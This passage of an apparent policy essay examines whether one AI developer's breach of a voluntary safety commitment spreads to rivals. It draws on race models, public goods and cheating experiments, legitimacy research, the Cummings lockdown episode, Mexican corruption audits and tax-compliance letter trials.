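When the risk of a setback was low, developers that openly refused to commit and played unsafe dominated. Committed punishers dominated in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and developers that played safe without committing dominated at higher risks. Punishing only broken commitments worked better than punishing all unsafe play, which discouraged risk-taking even where the model counts it as beneficial. The results were similar when an institution did the punishing, although a smaller penalty worked less well in the dilemma zone. But when punishing slowed the partner as much as the offender, developers that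 made commitments they did not intend to keep survived in the population.

The model's results depend heavily on two features. First, its developers notice every violation, so it has no equivalent of poor detection lowering q below 1. Second, committed developers play unsafe against any developer that refuses to commit. Real developers can't target their restraint like this. If Larkspur tests a model before release, that restraint applies to its competition with every company, including those that never signed anything.

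The White House accord of September 2026 lacks a stated penalty, which is the main element of the model. The model therefore supports adding sanctions to voluntary commitments more strongly than it supports relying on commitments without them. It also covers only pairs of developers. Han and colleagues expect larger groups to behave similarly but leave group commitments to future work.

### When the fear of being copied supports restraint

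Copying can also sustain a commitment. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. If either firm gets ahead of the safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

When that risk is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, a firm can gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so racing at full speed forever is no longer an equilibrium (a pattern that neither firm would gain by departing from alone). In between, racing and restraint are both equilibria. In one example of the middle case, a leading firm would earn about 1.5% less if it slowed down until a rival racing at full speed caught up than if it raced from the start, so it doesn't slow down. It would earn more by slowing down if it could count on the rival to show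 restraint too.

One strategy that supports restraint is to comply until any firm breaches the agreement and then race forever. Each firm complies because it expects its rivals to answer a breach by breaching too. That response is a sanction, and S in the compliance condition is the profit lost in the race that follows. If Dunmore would keep testing whatever Larkspur did, Larkspur would have less to lose by stopping its own tests.

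This strategy works only if firms can detect departures fairly quickly. Fudenberg and Koh find that in part of the middle range, restraint holds only if the delay before a rival can see a firm's new capabilities is short enough. Developers also dispute whether a breach has happened, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex. If firms respond to any departure by racing forever, a disagreement over one ambiguous footnote could end the agreement.

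Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. In the model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on building stronger models. Each gains the full benefit of arriving early but counts only a third of the risk that its speed adds. Each lab chooses 50%, whereas a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would set the share at 0.06%. A voluntary pledge to follow that rule would fail even if nobody had broken it yet, because each lab would gain by speeding up (in the compliance condition, g is already too large when m is zero).

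If one lab held to the pledge anyway, the other two would slow down only to 35%, and the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if the rule bound all three. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario, so comparing the figures is more informative than the figures themselves. Gan's analysis also shows that g need not rise with m. A small act of restraint by one lab can lead its rivals to slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is relative to what a lab keeps without winning. A small acceleration could also lead to either response.

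Gan applies the model to the White House accord, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. Even if the audits led every lab to increase the share of its computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would respond by racing harder, and the risk would fall only to 53.6%.

Market conditions alone can produce this pressure. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a certain market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has negative expected value for them. They also show that splitting the industry into more firms makes matters worse, because more of a fixed pool of resources goes to speed and less to safety.

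### Gaining by keeping a promise

A breach could also make the remaining promises more valuable. Suppose newspapers report that Larkspur skipped its tests, and hospitals and banks start looking for a supplier that didn't. Dunmore would lose those new customers if it broke its own promise, so its g might fall from 10 to 7 instead of rising to 14. Since 7 is less than 12, Dunmore would then comply even if nobody formally punished Larkspur.

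In the baseline race model, one firm's breach can already change another's choice. In each round there is some chance that outsiders discover unsafe work, in which case customers refuse the product and a safe rival takes the whole market for that round. Take the values Han and colleagues use (a market worth 4 per round, a safety cost of 1 and an unsafe speed of 1.5), suppose the chance of discovery is 50%, and set aside the final prize and the risk of a setback. If one firm, Larkspur, plays safe, its rival Dunmore earns 1 by playing safe and 1.2 by playing unsafe, so Dunmore breaks the rule. If Larkspur plays unsafe, Dunmore earns 1.8 by playing safe and 1.5 by playing unsafe, so it keeps the rule. Larkspur's breach therefore leads Dunmore to comply, which is the reverse of contagion. With no chance of discovery, this effect disappears, and Dunmore earns 1.4 more per round by breaking the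 rule than by keeping it, whatever Larkspur does.

So the same model can predict contagion or its opposite, depending on whether developers care more about a distant prize or about customers who might find them out. But a 50% chance of discovery is a demanding assumption, as is customers leaving at once. Someone also has to investigate. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), journalists investigate developers and advise users, who bear the cost of the investigation and can refuse unsafe products. Outlets that don't investigate give random advice. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which models repeated interactions between users and developers, finds that weak enforcement can let unsafe strategies persist or even dominate.

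Customers may also pay for safety directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on another firm's AI model and bear costs when it is unsafe. The provider can charge these companies more for a safer model, and competition among them generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. But this gives a developer reason to prevent only the harms its customers will pay to prevent. A bank will pay extra for a model that doesn't leak its data. It has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, though severe risks of that kind are the main concern of the safety frameworks.

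## Laboratory experiments on watching others break a rule

In the models, a breach can spread, stop, or make a rival more careful, depending on numbers that nobody has measured for AI developers. Experiments can at least show how people respond, because a researcher can let one group see a violation and another group see none, then compare what they do next. That comparison isn't possible for Dunmore, since nobody can observe what it would have done if Larkspur had kept its rule.

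### Why contributions shrink among willing people

Economists often study conditional cooperation with a public goods game. Four people get 20 tokens each and decide how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so it earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the person who gave it. If all four give everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. If one person keeps everything while the others give everything, that person ends up with 44 tokens and the others with 24 each.

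Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, had 44 students in Zurich play this game once. Each student filled in a table of how much they would give for each average contribution the other three might make, from 0 to 20. A random draw then made the table binding for one member of each group, which gave everyone a reason to fill it in honestly. The table shows what the same person would do if the others cooperated and if they didn't, which we can't see for Dunmore.

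Half of the 44 students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen gave nothing whatever the others did. Six roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more, and three fitted no pattern. Only four students matched the others exactly. Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others, and only 12% of the entries in their tables were higher than what the others gave.

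This shading is enough to ruin cooperation. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, collected the same tables from 140 students and also had them play ten rounds, in groups that changed every round. Contributions started at an average of about 8 tokens and fell in all six sessions, by roughly 0.6 tokens a round. The average table amounted to giving about one token plus 42.5% of what the others gave. If everyone followed that rule and expected each round to be like the last, contributions would go like this:

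1. In round 1, everyone gives 8 tokens.
2. In round 2, everyone expects the others to give 8 and gives 0.956 + 0.425 × 8, or about 4.4.
3. In round 3, everyone expects 4.4 and gives 2.8.
4. In round 4, everyone expects 2.8 and gives 2.1, after which contributions level off at about 1.7.

The actual decline was slower. Students only partly revised their expectations towards what they had just seen, and they gave somewhat more than their tables implied, especially in the early rounds.

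Fischbacher and Gächter then used simulations to find out why contributions fell. When they replaced the students with simulated players who contributed exactly what they expected others to contribute, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens, even if those players formed expectations the way the real students did. When they gave every player the same average table, so that nobody was a pure free rider, contributions fell almost as much as with the real mix of players, except in the last rounds. The decline would therefore happen without free riders, although they speed it up.

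Unlike the threshold cascade, this route to failure doesn't need anyone to go first. Suppose six developers each want to test their models about as thoroughly as their rivals do, but each settles for slightly less than it thinks the others are doing. Testing could then shrink with every release without any developer doing something that outsiders would call a breach. The Zurich students had promised nothing, and a written commitment ought to help because it sets a standard that doesn't fall when rivals do less. How much it helps depends on the wording. Developers can gradually do less under a promise of safeguards that "sufficiently" reduce a risk, which they can't do under a promise to publish a report by a certain date.

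### Bad examples and good ones

In the public goods game, another player's selfishness also costs you money, so a person who gives less may be reacting to the loss. Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2022) removed that complication in *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance*. They gave 842 students at the University of Pennsylvania $10 each in experimental money, and another $10 to a charity the student had chosen. Each student chose 20 times whether to give money to the charity, take money from it or do neither. No student's choice affected another student's earnings or charity, and students could not punish each other. In the compliance condition, little besides n, the weight people give to the norm, could therefore produce an effect.

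In separate surveys, people agreed that taking from the charity was the least appropriate thing to do. More than 40% of the students still took from the charity in the first round, before seeing anyone else's choice.

The researchers then put the students into groups of two or four. Some students saw none of the others' choices, some saw every choice the others in their group had made, and the rest saw both the choices and whether each of the others had correctly answered a question about when Philadelphia's baseball team last won the World Series. The answer was a crude sign of similarity, since it might suggest that someone supported the same team.

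| | Saw nothing | Saw others' choices | Saw choices and similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in the charity's money since the first round | −$0.49 | −$2.19 | −$0.75 |
| Response to each dollar others took | – | −$0.24 | −$0.12 |
| Response to each dollar others gave | – | No detectable effect | +$0.20 |

Students who saw only the choices copied the bad examples and ignored the good ones. Bicchieri and colleagues suspect that this was self-serving, because students earned money by copying a bad example and lost it by copying a good one. In another experiment with 174 students, they found evidence that watching people take from the charity made taking seem less wrong, so what people do (a descriptive norm) can weaken beliefs about what they should do (an injunctive norm).

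The students who had behaved best at first changed the most. Those who had started by giving to the charity became $5.12 less generous on average if they saw the others' choices, and $1.31 less generous if they didn't. Students who had started by taking barely changed. If developers behave similarly, the most careful ones would lower their standards the most, and a breach by a company with a poor reputation would reduce compliance mainly at companies with better ones.

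Similarity helped because the students began to follow good examples as well as bad ones, and the two influences roughly cancelled out. The charity's money fell slightly more than it did among students who saw nothing, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among the students who saw the baseball answers, those in groups whose members had all answered alike responded to both kinds of example, while those in mixed groups responded only to the bad ones. In 71 of the 78 groups that had answered alike, everyone had got the answer wrong.

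This result calls for caution for two reasons. The experiment had no condition in which students saw randomly generated answers, so, as the researchers acknowledge, simply seeing extra information could explain part of the effect. Similarity also mostly kept compliance from getting worse, and a large minority took from the charity from the start. Bicchieri and colleagues conclude that punishment is not always needed to sustain a norm, while Fischbacher and Gächter think cooperation will unravel without support from something like punishment, communication or well-designed institutions. The second view seems safer for AI, because safeguards against severe harm should do more than keep compliance from getting worse.

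Bicchieri and colleagues cite two earlier works that also reported large effects from bad examples: Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg's *The Spreading of Disorder* (2008) and a well-known cheating experiment whose data nobody can now check.

### Cheaters from inside and outside the group

In the cheating experiment reported in *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior*, Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2009) gave 141 students at Carnegie Mellon University five minutes to solve 20 number puzzles, too little time for anyone to finish. Students earned 50 cents for each puzzle they solved. In one condition the experimenter checked the answers. In the other three, students shredded their worksheets and paid themselves from an envelope, so they could claim whatever they liked.

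In two of the shredder conditions, an actor posing as a student stood up after about a minute, announced that he had solved everything, and left with all the money. He wore either a plain T-shirt, which made him look like one of the participants, or a T-shirt from the nearby University of Pittsburgh.

After seeing the apparent fellow student cheat, 9 of 37 students (24%) claimed to have solved all 20 puzzles, compared with 1 of 28 (4%) after seeing the apparent outsider cheat. The outsider group also claimed fewer solutions on average than students who had seen no cheater. Both actors got away with it, so a lower estimated chance of being caught can't explain the difference. In a second experiment, with 92 students, the actor only asked aloud whether it was OK to cheat, and cheating fell even though the experimenter answered, "You can do whatever you want."

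Critics have questioned the data in other papers by Gino and by Ariely. Many Co-Authors is a website where Gino's co-authors report who collected the data for their joint papers. In its entry for this paper, *Paper #135*, Ayal and Ariely both state that they never had the raw data for either experiment and that no data are available for reproducing the results. Ayal reports that Gino was involved in collecting the data, and Ariely doesn't know whether she was. This doesn't prove that anything is wrong with the data, but it means neither co-author can vouch for them. By contrast, Bicchieri and colleagues have put their data online.

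Ayal defends the main finding by pointing to three other studies, but they offer uneven support. In the first, a 1990 experiment by Cialdini and colleagues, people who saw someone drop litter in a clean place littered less, while those who saw it in a dirty place littered more. This suggests that a lone violation can remind people of the rule, but the experiment didn't compare insiders with outsiders. Gino and colleagues also describe its results the wrong way round. The second, by Aksoy and Palma, found that people cheated more when members of their own group were watching than when outsiders were. It tested the effect of being watched, not of watching someone else break a rule, as the 2009 experiment did. Only the third, by Vives, Cikara and FeldmanHall, tests much the same thing as the 2009 experiment. As Ayal summarises it, bad behavior by a member of people's own group encouraged them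 to behave badly too, unless that member's behavior was too extreme, and bad behavior by an outsider led them to behave better.

Developers might be expected to react the same way. A breach by a respected peer would spread, while a breach by a company that others look down on would give them a chance to look good. The evidence for the first effect is decent. The evidence for the second comes mainly from Vives and colleagues, and from an experiment that should count for very little until it is replicated. Bicchieri and colleagues did not find the second effect. Students in their mixed groups still followed bad examples, though perhaps more weakly.

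### Leaders and teams

AI developers are organisations, so a rival's breach can only affect their conduct through the people who run them. *Do Leaders Affect Ethical Conduct?* (d'Adda, Darai and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to testing this in a laboratory, using small artificial firms that competed with each other. Misreporting raised a firm's own earnings but harmed all the firms, much as a scandal at one AI developer could damage trust in the rest. The researchers chose each firm's leader at random because dishonest people in real companies may seek out dishonest bosses, which would make the bosses look more influential than they are.

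Leaders could make statements to their group and decide how to divide financial rewards, and both affected how honestly their followers behaved. Leaders who had probably cheated in an earlier task were more likely to encourage dishonesty, and the groups that happened to get them misreported more. A second experiment without direct competition showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

Team members may also influence their leaders. In a study of dishonesty among team leaders, Grosch, Mueller and Rau (2025) found signs that female leaders acted dishonestly when they expected most of their team to do so.

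Neither experiment tested whether one firm copies another, but they suggest that a firm's response to a rival's breach depends on who is in charge. News of Larkspur's skipped test may do little harm inside Dunmore if Dunmore's chief executive calls it a disgrace and keeps paying bonuses for careful work. But if the chief executive pays bonuses for launch dates and tells staff that Larkspur is now six weeks ahead, they will conclude that launching quickly matters more than testing. The results were stronger under competition, which is worrying because AI developers compete intensely.

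### From students to AI developers

The sums at stake in these experiments were tiny. Bicchieri and colleagues picked one student per session, out of about 16, and paid only that student according to a choice he or she had made. A student who took everything from the charity in every round could therefore expect to gain about 60 cents. Students who broke a norm for so little can't have been very committed to it. An AI developer may have billions of dollars at stake in a launch, so both g, the gain from breaking the rule, and S, the loss from a sanction, could far outweigh any change in n.

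Norms could still affect compliance through individuals within a company. An engineer deciding whether to object to a rushed test, or a lawyer deciding how far to stretch a definition, doesn't receive most of the gain from an early release. Their reluctance is one obstacle to breaking a commitment, and it could weaken when they see other companies breaking theirs. None of these experiments observed such people at work.

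The experimental results probably understate how well AI developers would keep their commitments, because the participants were anonymous. Fischbacher and Gächter reshuffled their groups so that students had little reason to build a reputation. The leading AI developers face the same few rivals for years, under their own names, and may keep a promise because they expect that breaking it would lead others to break theirs. Small numbers alone don't seem to protect compliance much, though, since Bicchieri and colleagues found no difference between groups of two and groups of four.

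The students also saw far more violations than developers do, and clearer ones. Each student in the charity game could see exactly how much the others had taken, and taking was common from the first round. A developer sees a handful of cases among dozens of releases, and in several the accused company says it followed its rules. OpenAI's rivals had to judge whether its reading of its own framework was an honest mistake or an excuse. *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* also raises the possibility that seeing someone break one norm makes people less willing to follow a different one. If that happens among developers, a skipped safety test at Larkspur could lead Dunmore to neglect the security of its model weights, and anyone checking only whether Dunmore had skipped the same test would miss this effect.

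## Surveys and natural experiments on legitimacy and fair treatment

The students in the charity experiment faced a rule that no authority had made or would enforce. Most real rules come from an authority, such as a government, a tax office or a chief executive. People's opinion of that authority may affect n, the weight they give to following the rule.

### Tyler's argument and its critics

In *Why People Obey the Law*, the psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people often obey because they believe they should, even when they are unlikely to get caught. As Rorie, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, explain the theory, fair procedures lead people to see the authorities and the law as legitimate, and that belief leads them to comply. How an authority reaches a decision matters more than whether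 people like the result. Tyler thinks people judge fairness by six things:

- **Voice:** they can give their side of the story, and the authority considers it.
- **Consistency:** the authority applies its rules in the same way to different people and over time.
- **Impartiality:** the authority decides on the facts, without bias.
- **Accuracy:** the authority uses the best information it can get, and does so openly.
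- **Correctability:** someone else can hear an appeal and fix mistakes.
- **Respect:** the authority treats them as valued members of the community.

A meta-analysis of 64 studies, mostly about the police and courts and covering about 112,000 people, found an average correlation of 0.47 between fair treatment and legitimacy, 0.14 between legitimacy and compliance, and 0.10 between fair treatment and compliance. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation that each pair has in common, which is about 22%, 2% and 1%. So people who feel fairly treated by the police also tend to see them as legitimate, but neither opinion strongly predicts whether they obey the law. The true links to compliance may be somewhat stronger, because the studies measured compliance in many different ways, some of them crude.

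Most of the studies also measured fair treatment, legitimacy and compliance at the same time, so they can't show which came first. Twelve of the 95 samples followed people over time. In those, legitimacy predicted later compliance, but fair treatment had no detectable direct effect on it. Results from one group of young men with long records of delinquency ran opposite to the order Tyler proposes, in which fair treatment leads to legitimacy. Those who saw the law as legitimate at 18 were more likely to report fair treatment at 19, but fair treatment at 18 did not predict legitimacy at 19.

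The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep accepted in 2017 that fairness, legitimacy and compliance are correlated, but their main objection was that nobody had shown that treating people more fairly makes them more law-abiding. Tyler replied that experiments and other causal studies from different fields provided enough evidence to go ahead with police reforms, according to a summary of the exchange in *Recent publications on procedural fairness* (2017). Nagin and Telep (2020) reviewed the newer studies in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* and reached much the same conclusion. *The limits of procedural justice* adds that there is little evidence for another claim behind the reforms, that fair procedures matter more than fair outcomes in winning the public's cooperation.

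Trials give some support to Tyler's account. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Procedural justice and police legitimacy*, reviewed programs in which police officers deliberately listened, stayed neutral and showed respect. The programs improved people's views of how the police treated them, as well as a combined measure of compliance and cooperation. But they did not make the police seem more legitimate, so any effect of fairness on behavior came by a different route from the one Tyler describes. In his thesis, Krisztián Pósch used a randomised trial in Scotland and several online experiments, and found that fair treatment played a central causal role. Overall, the evidence that fair treatment changes what people think of an authority is decent, but the evidence that it changes whether they obey is much weaker.

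### Nursing homes, polluters and taxpayers

Company managers can resent unfair treatment too. In 1987 the Australian government took over the inspection of nursing homes and introduced 31 standards of care. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, compared two rounds of inspections, mostly 18 to 20 months apart, to see which homes had improved. They also asked the managers about six aspects of fairness, and nearly 200 answered the main questionnaire.

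Only one aspect, which Makkai and Braithwaite call control, predicted improvement. It is close to what Tyler calls voice, and it covers whether managers felt that the inspectors had listened to them and that what they said had influenced the ratings. Consistency, meaning equal treatment of different businesses, did not predict improvement. Even the result for control is open to doubt, because the managers answered these questions after the second inspection, and those whose homes had just done well may have been more willing to say that the inspectors had listened.

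Makkai and Braithwaite also quote the head of an American nursing home association as saying that an owner who thought a fine was unfair would take the money out of residents' food or medical supplies and blame the officials. An AI developer that resented a penalty could similarly cut its safety team's budget, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

Fear of punishment did not explain the managers' conduct well either. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1991) used interviews with 410 of them and found some evidence that managers complied better if they expected inspectors to detect violations. The likelihood and severity of punishment after detection made no detectable difference, perhaps partly because the government had few sanctions to choose from. In the compliance condition, q combines the chance of detection with the chance of a sanction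 once detected, and only the first seemed to matter here.

Rorie and colleagues tested whether Tyler's theory applies to corporate pollution by asking business professionals how they would act in hypothetical situations. Fairness and legitimacy mattered only when managers had direct contact with the regulators. If the finding carries over to AI, a developer that signed a pledge and never heard from an official again would give the government's fairness little weight. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, have direct contact with the government institutes that test their models.

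The psychologist Kristina Murphy surveyed Australians whom the tax office had caught in tax avoidance schemes. Murphy argues that unfair treatment makes people less compliant by weakening their belief in the tax office's legitimacy. One set of surveys recorded how fairly people felt the office had treated them, then their views on its legitimacy two years later, and their compliance four years after that. This order makes it harder to argue that later conduct shaped the earlier answers, though much else can change in six years.

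The "slippery slope" framework explains tax compliance by trust and power. Trust is the belief that the authorities mean well and work for the common good, and power is the belief that they can catch and punish evaders. Either one can produce high compliance, but trust makes compliance voluntary, while power makes it depend on fear of getting caught. Batrancea, Nichita and colleagues (2019), in *Trust and Power as Determinants of Tax Compliance across 44 Nations*, tested this by randomly giving 14,509 students one of four scenarios, in which trust and power were each either high or low.

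Trust in the authorities and the authorities' power both increased the share of tax that students intended to pay, and this held across very different countries. Each added less when the other was already high, although Batrancea and colleagues had expected power to work better where trust was high.

That result matters for the White House accord of September 2026, which has no stated penalty and therefore very little power to enforce compliance. Compliance with such an agreement depends mostly on trust, so losing trust would reduce it more than under an agreement with real penalties. But the result comes from students saying what they would do about imaginary taxes, which is much weaker evidence than records of what taxpayers did after receiving letters from a tax office.

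### Dominic Cummings and the English lockdown

On 22 May 2020, two British newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's senior aide, had broken the COVID-19 lockdown rules by travelling 420 km to a family estate with his child and his wife, who was thought to have the virus. Other senior figures who had broken the rules earlier had quickly apologised and resigned. Cummings did neither, and the government defended him.

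*The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020) analysed about 220,000 survey responses given by 40,000 people between late April and mid-June. In England, confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic fell by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale between 21 and 25 May, according to City A.M.'s *Dominic Cummings' lockdown trip harmed confidence in Covid-19 response*. There was no similar fall in Scotland and Wales, where people rated their own governments, or in confidence in the health service or the supply of food and medicine. These comparisons make general gloom about the pandemic an unlikely explanation for the fall.

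Cummings may not deserve all the blame, however. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to non-peer reviewed survey about the Cummings effect*, the sociologist Robert Dingwall suggested that the trip may have been the last straw after earlier breaches by other public figures. He also contrasted the government's response with Scotland's, where the chief medical officer had been forced to resign. It wasn't clear that the Scottish case had damaged trust in the same way, partly because the authorities had acted decisively.

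The evidence that people changed their behavior is much weaker. Compliance was already falling gradually before 22 May. Over the next three weeks, the gap between England and the other two nations grew, which is consistent with a Cummings effect. But England had also begun to ease its lockdown that month, while Scotland and Wales had kept theirs. *Public behaviour in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* offers further explanations for the decline across the UK that summer: the official slogan had changed from "stay at home" to the vaguer "stay alert", the rules kept changing, and fewer people knew what they were.

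In *Has there been a "Cummings effect" on lockdown compliance?*, Calcea (2020) found from phone data that driving and walking rose sharply while the Cummings story was in the news, but cautioned that a causal link was hard to prove. The government had allowed unlimited outdoor exercise in England only nine days before the story broke, which could also explain some of the increase.

The loss of confidence seems to have changed the average person's compliance only a tiny amount. Wright, Steptoe and Fancourt (2021), in *Predictors of self-reported adherence to COVID-19 guidelines*, tracked 51,600 adults through the first three months of lockdown. When a person's confidence in the government rose, that person reported slightly better compliance in the next survey. Many other factors, including loneliness, anxiety and knowledge of the virus, did not predict a change in compliance. The implied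 effect is tiny because both the link between confidence and compliance and the fall in confidence were small.

A tiny average change can matter in a country of 67 million people, especially if people copy one another. It matters less among six AI developers, where a slightly weaker sense of duty would have no effect unless it led one of them to break a commitment.

Opposite reactions could also cancel out in the average. Jackson, Bradford and colleagues (2020), in *Public compliance and COVID-19*, surveyed about a thousand people in ten British cities in early June. Of those who had heard the story, 84% thought Cummings's actions were unjustified and 68% were angry. People who thought it was acceptable to bend the rules when they needed to were less likely to keep their distance from others, and they often believed that people in power bend the rules too. But people who were angry at Cummings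 were more likely to comply.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that Cummings became a useful example of how not to behave. *Social norms, social identities and the COVID-19 pandemic* explains the split by whether people saw him as one of their own. Those who did could take his conduct as a guide to what was normal, while those who saw him as an outsider could take it as a reason to do the opposite. This fits the experiment by Vives and colleagues on cheating by insiders and outsiders. However, people who already took the rules seriously were presumably both angrier and more compliant, so anger may not have changed anyone's behavior.

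### Corruption audits and cheating in Mexican schools

A better test of whether behavior changes comes from Mexico, where an independent federal agency audits how local governments spend money meant for projects that help the poor. Ajzenman (2021), in *The Power of Example*, studied what happened after an audit revealed that local officials had misused the money. Secondary school students in those municipalities became about 10% more likely to cheat on standardised national tests, and the effect lasted for more than a year. (The rise is relative: if 20 students in a thousand had cheated before, about 22 would do so afterwards.)

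The details in Ajzenman's 2018 working paper make the causal claim fairly convincing. The agency published each report about two years after the spending it examined. Cheating rose only when the public could read about the corruption, not when it took place, so a local crisis is unlikely to have caused both. Ajzenman also compared the same schools over time, measuring cheating with software that looked for pairs of classmates with suspiciously similar wrong answers. The reports had no detectable effect on primary school children, who presumably knew less about local politics.

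The test instructions made clear that the schools did not punish cheating, so a corrupt mayor could not have made it seem less risky. In the compliance condition, q·S was zero throughout, which leaves a fall in n as the most plausible explanation. Similarly, in surveys of adults, people whom interviewers happened to reach after a revelation gave about 30% more answers at odds with honesty and respect for rules than similar people reached before it.

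After learning that officials had misused public money, the students broke a different rule, even though they had not seen anyone cheat on a test. This supports the concern that a breach of one norm can weaken another.

The effect was larger where people had thought the governing party was honest, so a scandal seems to matter more when it comes as a surprise. By the same logic, other developers would learn more from a breach by a company known for caution than from another breach by a company they already distrust. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the published article, the effect was statistically significant only for the most serious quarter of corruption cases. A disputed footnote in a system card may therefore be too minor to have any such effect.

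The Mexican study is probably the best available evidence on how leaders' misconduct affects other people's honesty, but its subjects were teenagers with nothing at stake. An executive deciding whether to delay a model has to consider shareholders, lawyers and a rival's launch date. The mayors in the study also had clear authority over the students, whereas no AI developer governs another.

### Whose legitimacy a developer's breach would damage

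Tyler's theory requires an authority that makes the rules and a subject who decides whether to obey them. A developer that writes its own safety framework fills both roles. When it breaks that framework, at least three kinds of legitimacy could suffer, and the loss of each would affect rivals differently.

Inside a company, executives are the authority and staff are expected to follow their rules. Suppose Larkspur's executives decide that a "research preview" is not a release. Larkspur's engineers may conclude that the framework binds only people who lack the power to reinterpret it, much as some people in England concluded that there was one rule for them and another for those in charge. That could weaken compliance with Larkspur's other rules. But Dunmore's engineers were never bound by Larkspur's framework, and they have no obvious reason to respect their own company's framework less because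 Larkspur's executives behaved badly.

The breach is more likely to spread if the rule is shared, such as the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework or the White House accord's requirement for an outside audit. Dunmore signed the same text as Larkspur, so Larkspur's breach could change what Dunmore's executives think that text requires of anyone. Shared commitments also have few fair procedures that would help signatories keep believing in them. The accord names no neutral body to decide whether a signatory has broken it and provides no appeal. The signatories did have a voice, since they chose to sign, and executives may feel more bound by a promise they agreed to than by one imposed on them.

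A government that brokers a commitment also risks its own legitimacy, especially if it excuses a breach. The Cummings case is the closest parallel, because the government kept the rule-breaker in his job and lost public confidence as a result. Confidence in other governments and in the health service held up. If the White House overlooked a clear breach of its accord, developers might take its next request less seriously while still cooperating with California's regulators or the British institute that tests their models.

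If a shared commitment had lost its legitimacy, rivals would begin to neglect that commitment in particular. If the government had lost its legitimacy, rivals would also cooperate less with unrelated requests from the same officials. If only the company that broke its rule had lost legitimacy, the effects would appear mainly in its own later conduct and in the departure of its staff.

### Leniency towards the leading firms

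Governments may treat the largest developers more leniently because they depend on these companies for technology and expertise. If a smaller developer saw OpenAI or Google go unpunished for something it would expect to be punished for itself, it could reasonably call this unfair, since consistency is one of Tyler's criteria for fair treatment. Dingwall's comments on Cummings suggest that unequal treatment can anger people more than the original offence. In *Public opinion about the UK government during COVID-19*, one survey respondent complained that people who had obeyed the rules "were not considered the same as those with influence".

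It is less certain that such resentment would change a smaller firm's conduct. Makkai and Braithwaite asked nursing home managers about consistent treatment, and the answers did not predict which homes improved. Consistency may matter more in AI, because nursing homes rarely compete with a few famous rivals whose treatment makes the news. Still, the only direct evidence here from regulated businesses suggests that voice matters more than consistency.

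Smaller AI firms have a stronger complaint about how much say they had in the rules. If the steps in the White House accord became law, as its signatories suggested they might, developers such as Cohere and Mistral AI could have to follow rules that their biggest competitors helped shape. They might regard those rules as less legitimate even if the government enforced them evenly.

Unfairness is also unlikely to explain much of the existing gap between large and small developers. The smaller signatories of the 2023 White House commitments scored well below the leaders by the end of 2024, before the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think. Cost and staff shortages are simpler explanations, though the scores also depended on how much each company chose to publish.

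Large developers can also feel unfairly treated, especially if disclosing a risk brings them more criticism than publishing nothing would, as Calvin feared. An executive who thinks that regulators punish candour may disclose less next time while still following every other rule.

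## Field experiments and company data on tax compliance

Surveys about legitimacy record what people think of an authority and, often, only what they say they do. Tax offices can see more of what people do, because the law sets out what each taxpayer owes and officials record who paid and when. They also send enough letters to change a sentence in some at random and compare the results. Some cheating stays hidden, such as unreported cash income, just as outsiders can't see every safety test that an AI developer skips.

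### Letters about what other taxpayers do

If people comply partly because others do, telling them that most others comply should make them comply more. Hallsworth, List and colleagues (*The behavioralist as tax collector*, 2017) tested this in Britain on people who had missed the deadline for paying their tax. Some got the usual reminder letter, and others got one with an extra message. One message told them that nine out of ten people in the UK paid on time and that they were in the small minority who hadn't.

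The two experiments covered more than 200,000 people. Messages like this one increased the share who paid, and the most effective message raised the share paying within 23 days by about five percentage points. Messages about what other people do (a descriptive norm) worked better than messages about what other people think is right (an injunctive norm).

An older experiment in Minnesota was less encouraging. In *Do Normative Appeals Affect Tax Compliance?*, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (2001) studied two letters that the state sent to large groups of taxpayers in the mid-1990s. One letter said that taxes pay for valuable services, and the other said that most people comply. A control group got no letter. The researchers compared how much each group's reported income and tax payments changed between the 1993 and 1994 tax years, which removes the effect of anything that changed for everyone,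 such as the economy.

Blumenthal and colleagues found little evidence that the letters had any overall effect. Some groups of taxpayers seemed to respond, but testing enough groups will usually turn up a few that appear to respond by chance.

Stephen Coleman, who directed the Minnesota project, was more positive than a group of outside economists about the letter on other people's compliance, and the state tested it again. Coleman (2007) reports in *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* that the second trial confirmed that people who overestimate how many others cheat will comply more if they learn the true rate. Any effect was probably small, since a large one would have shown up in both his analysis and theirs.

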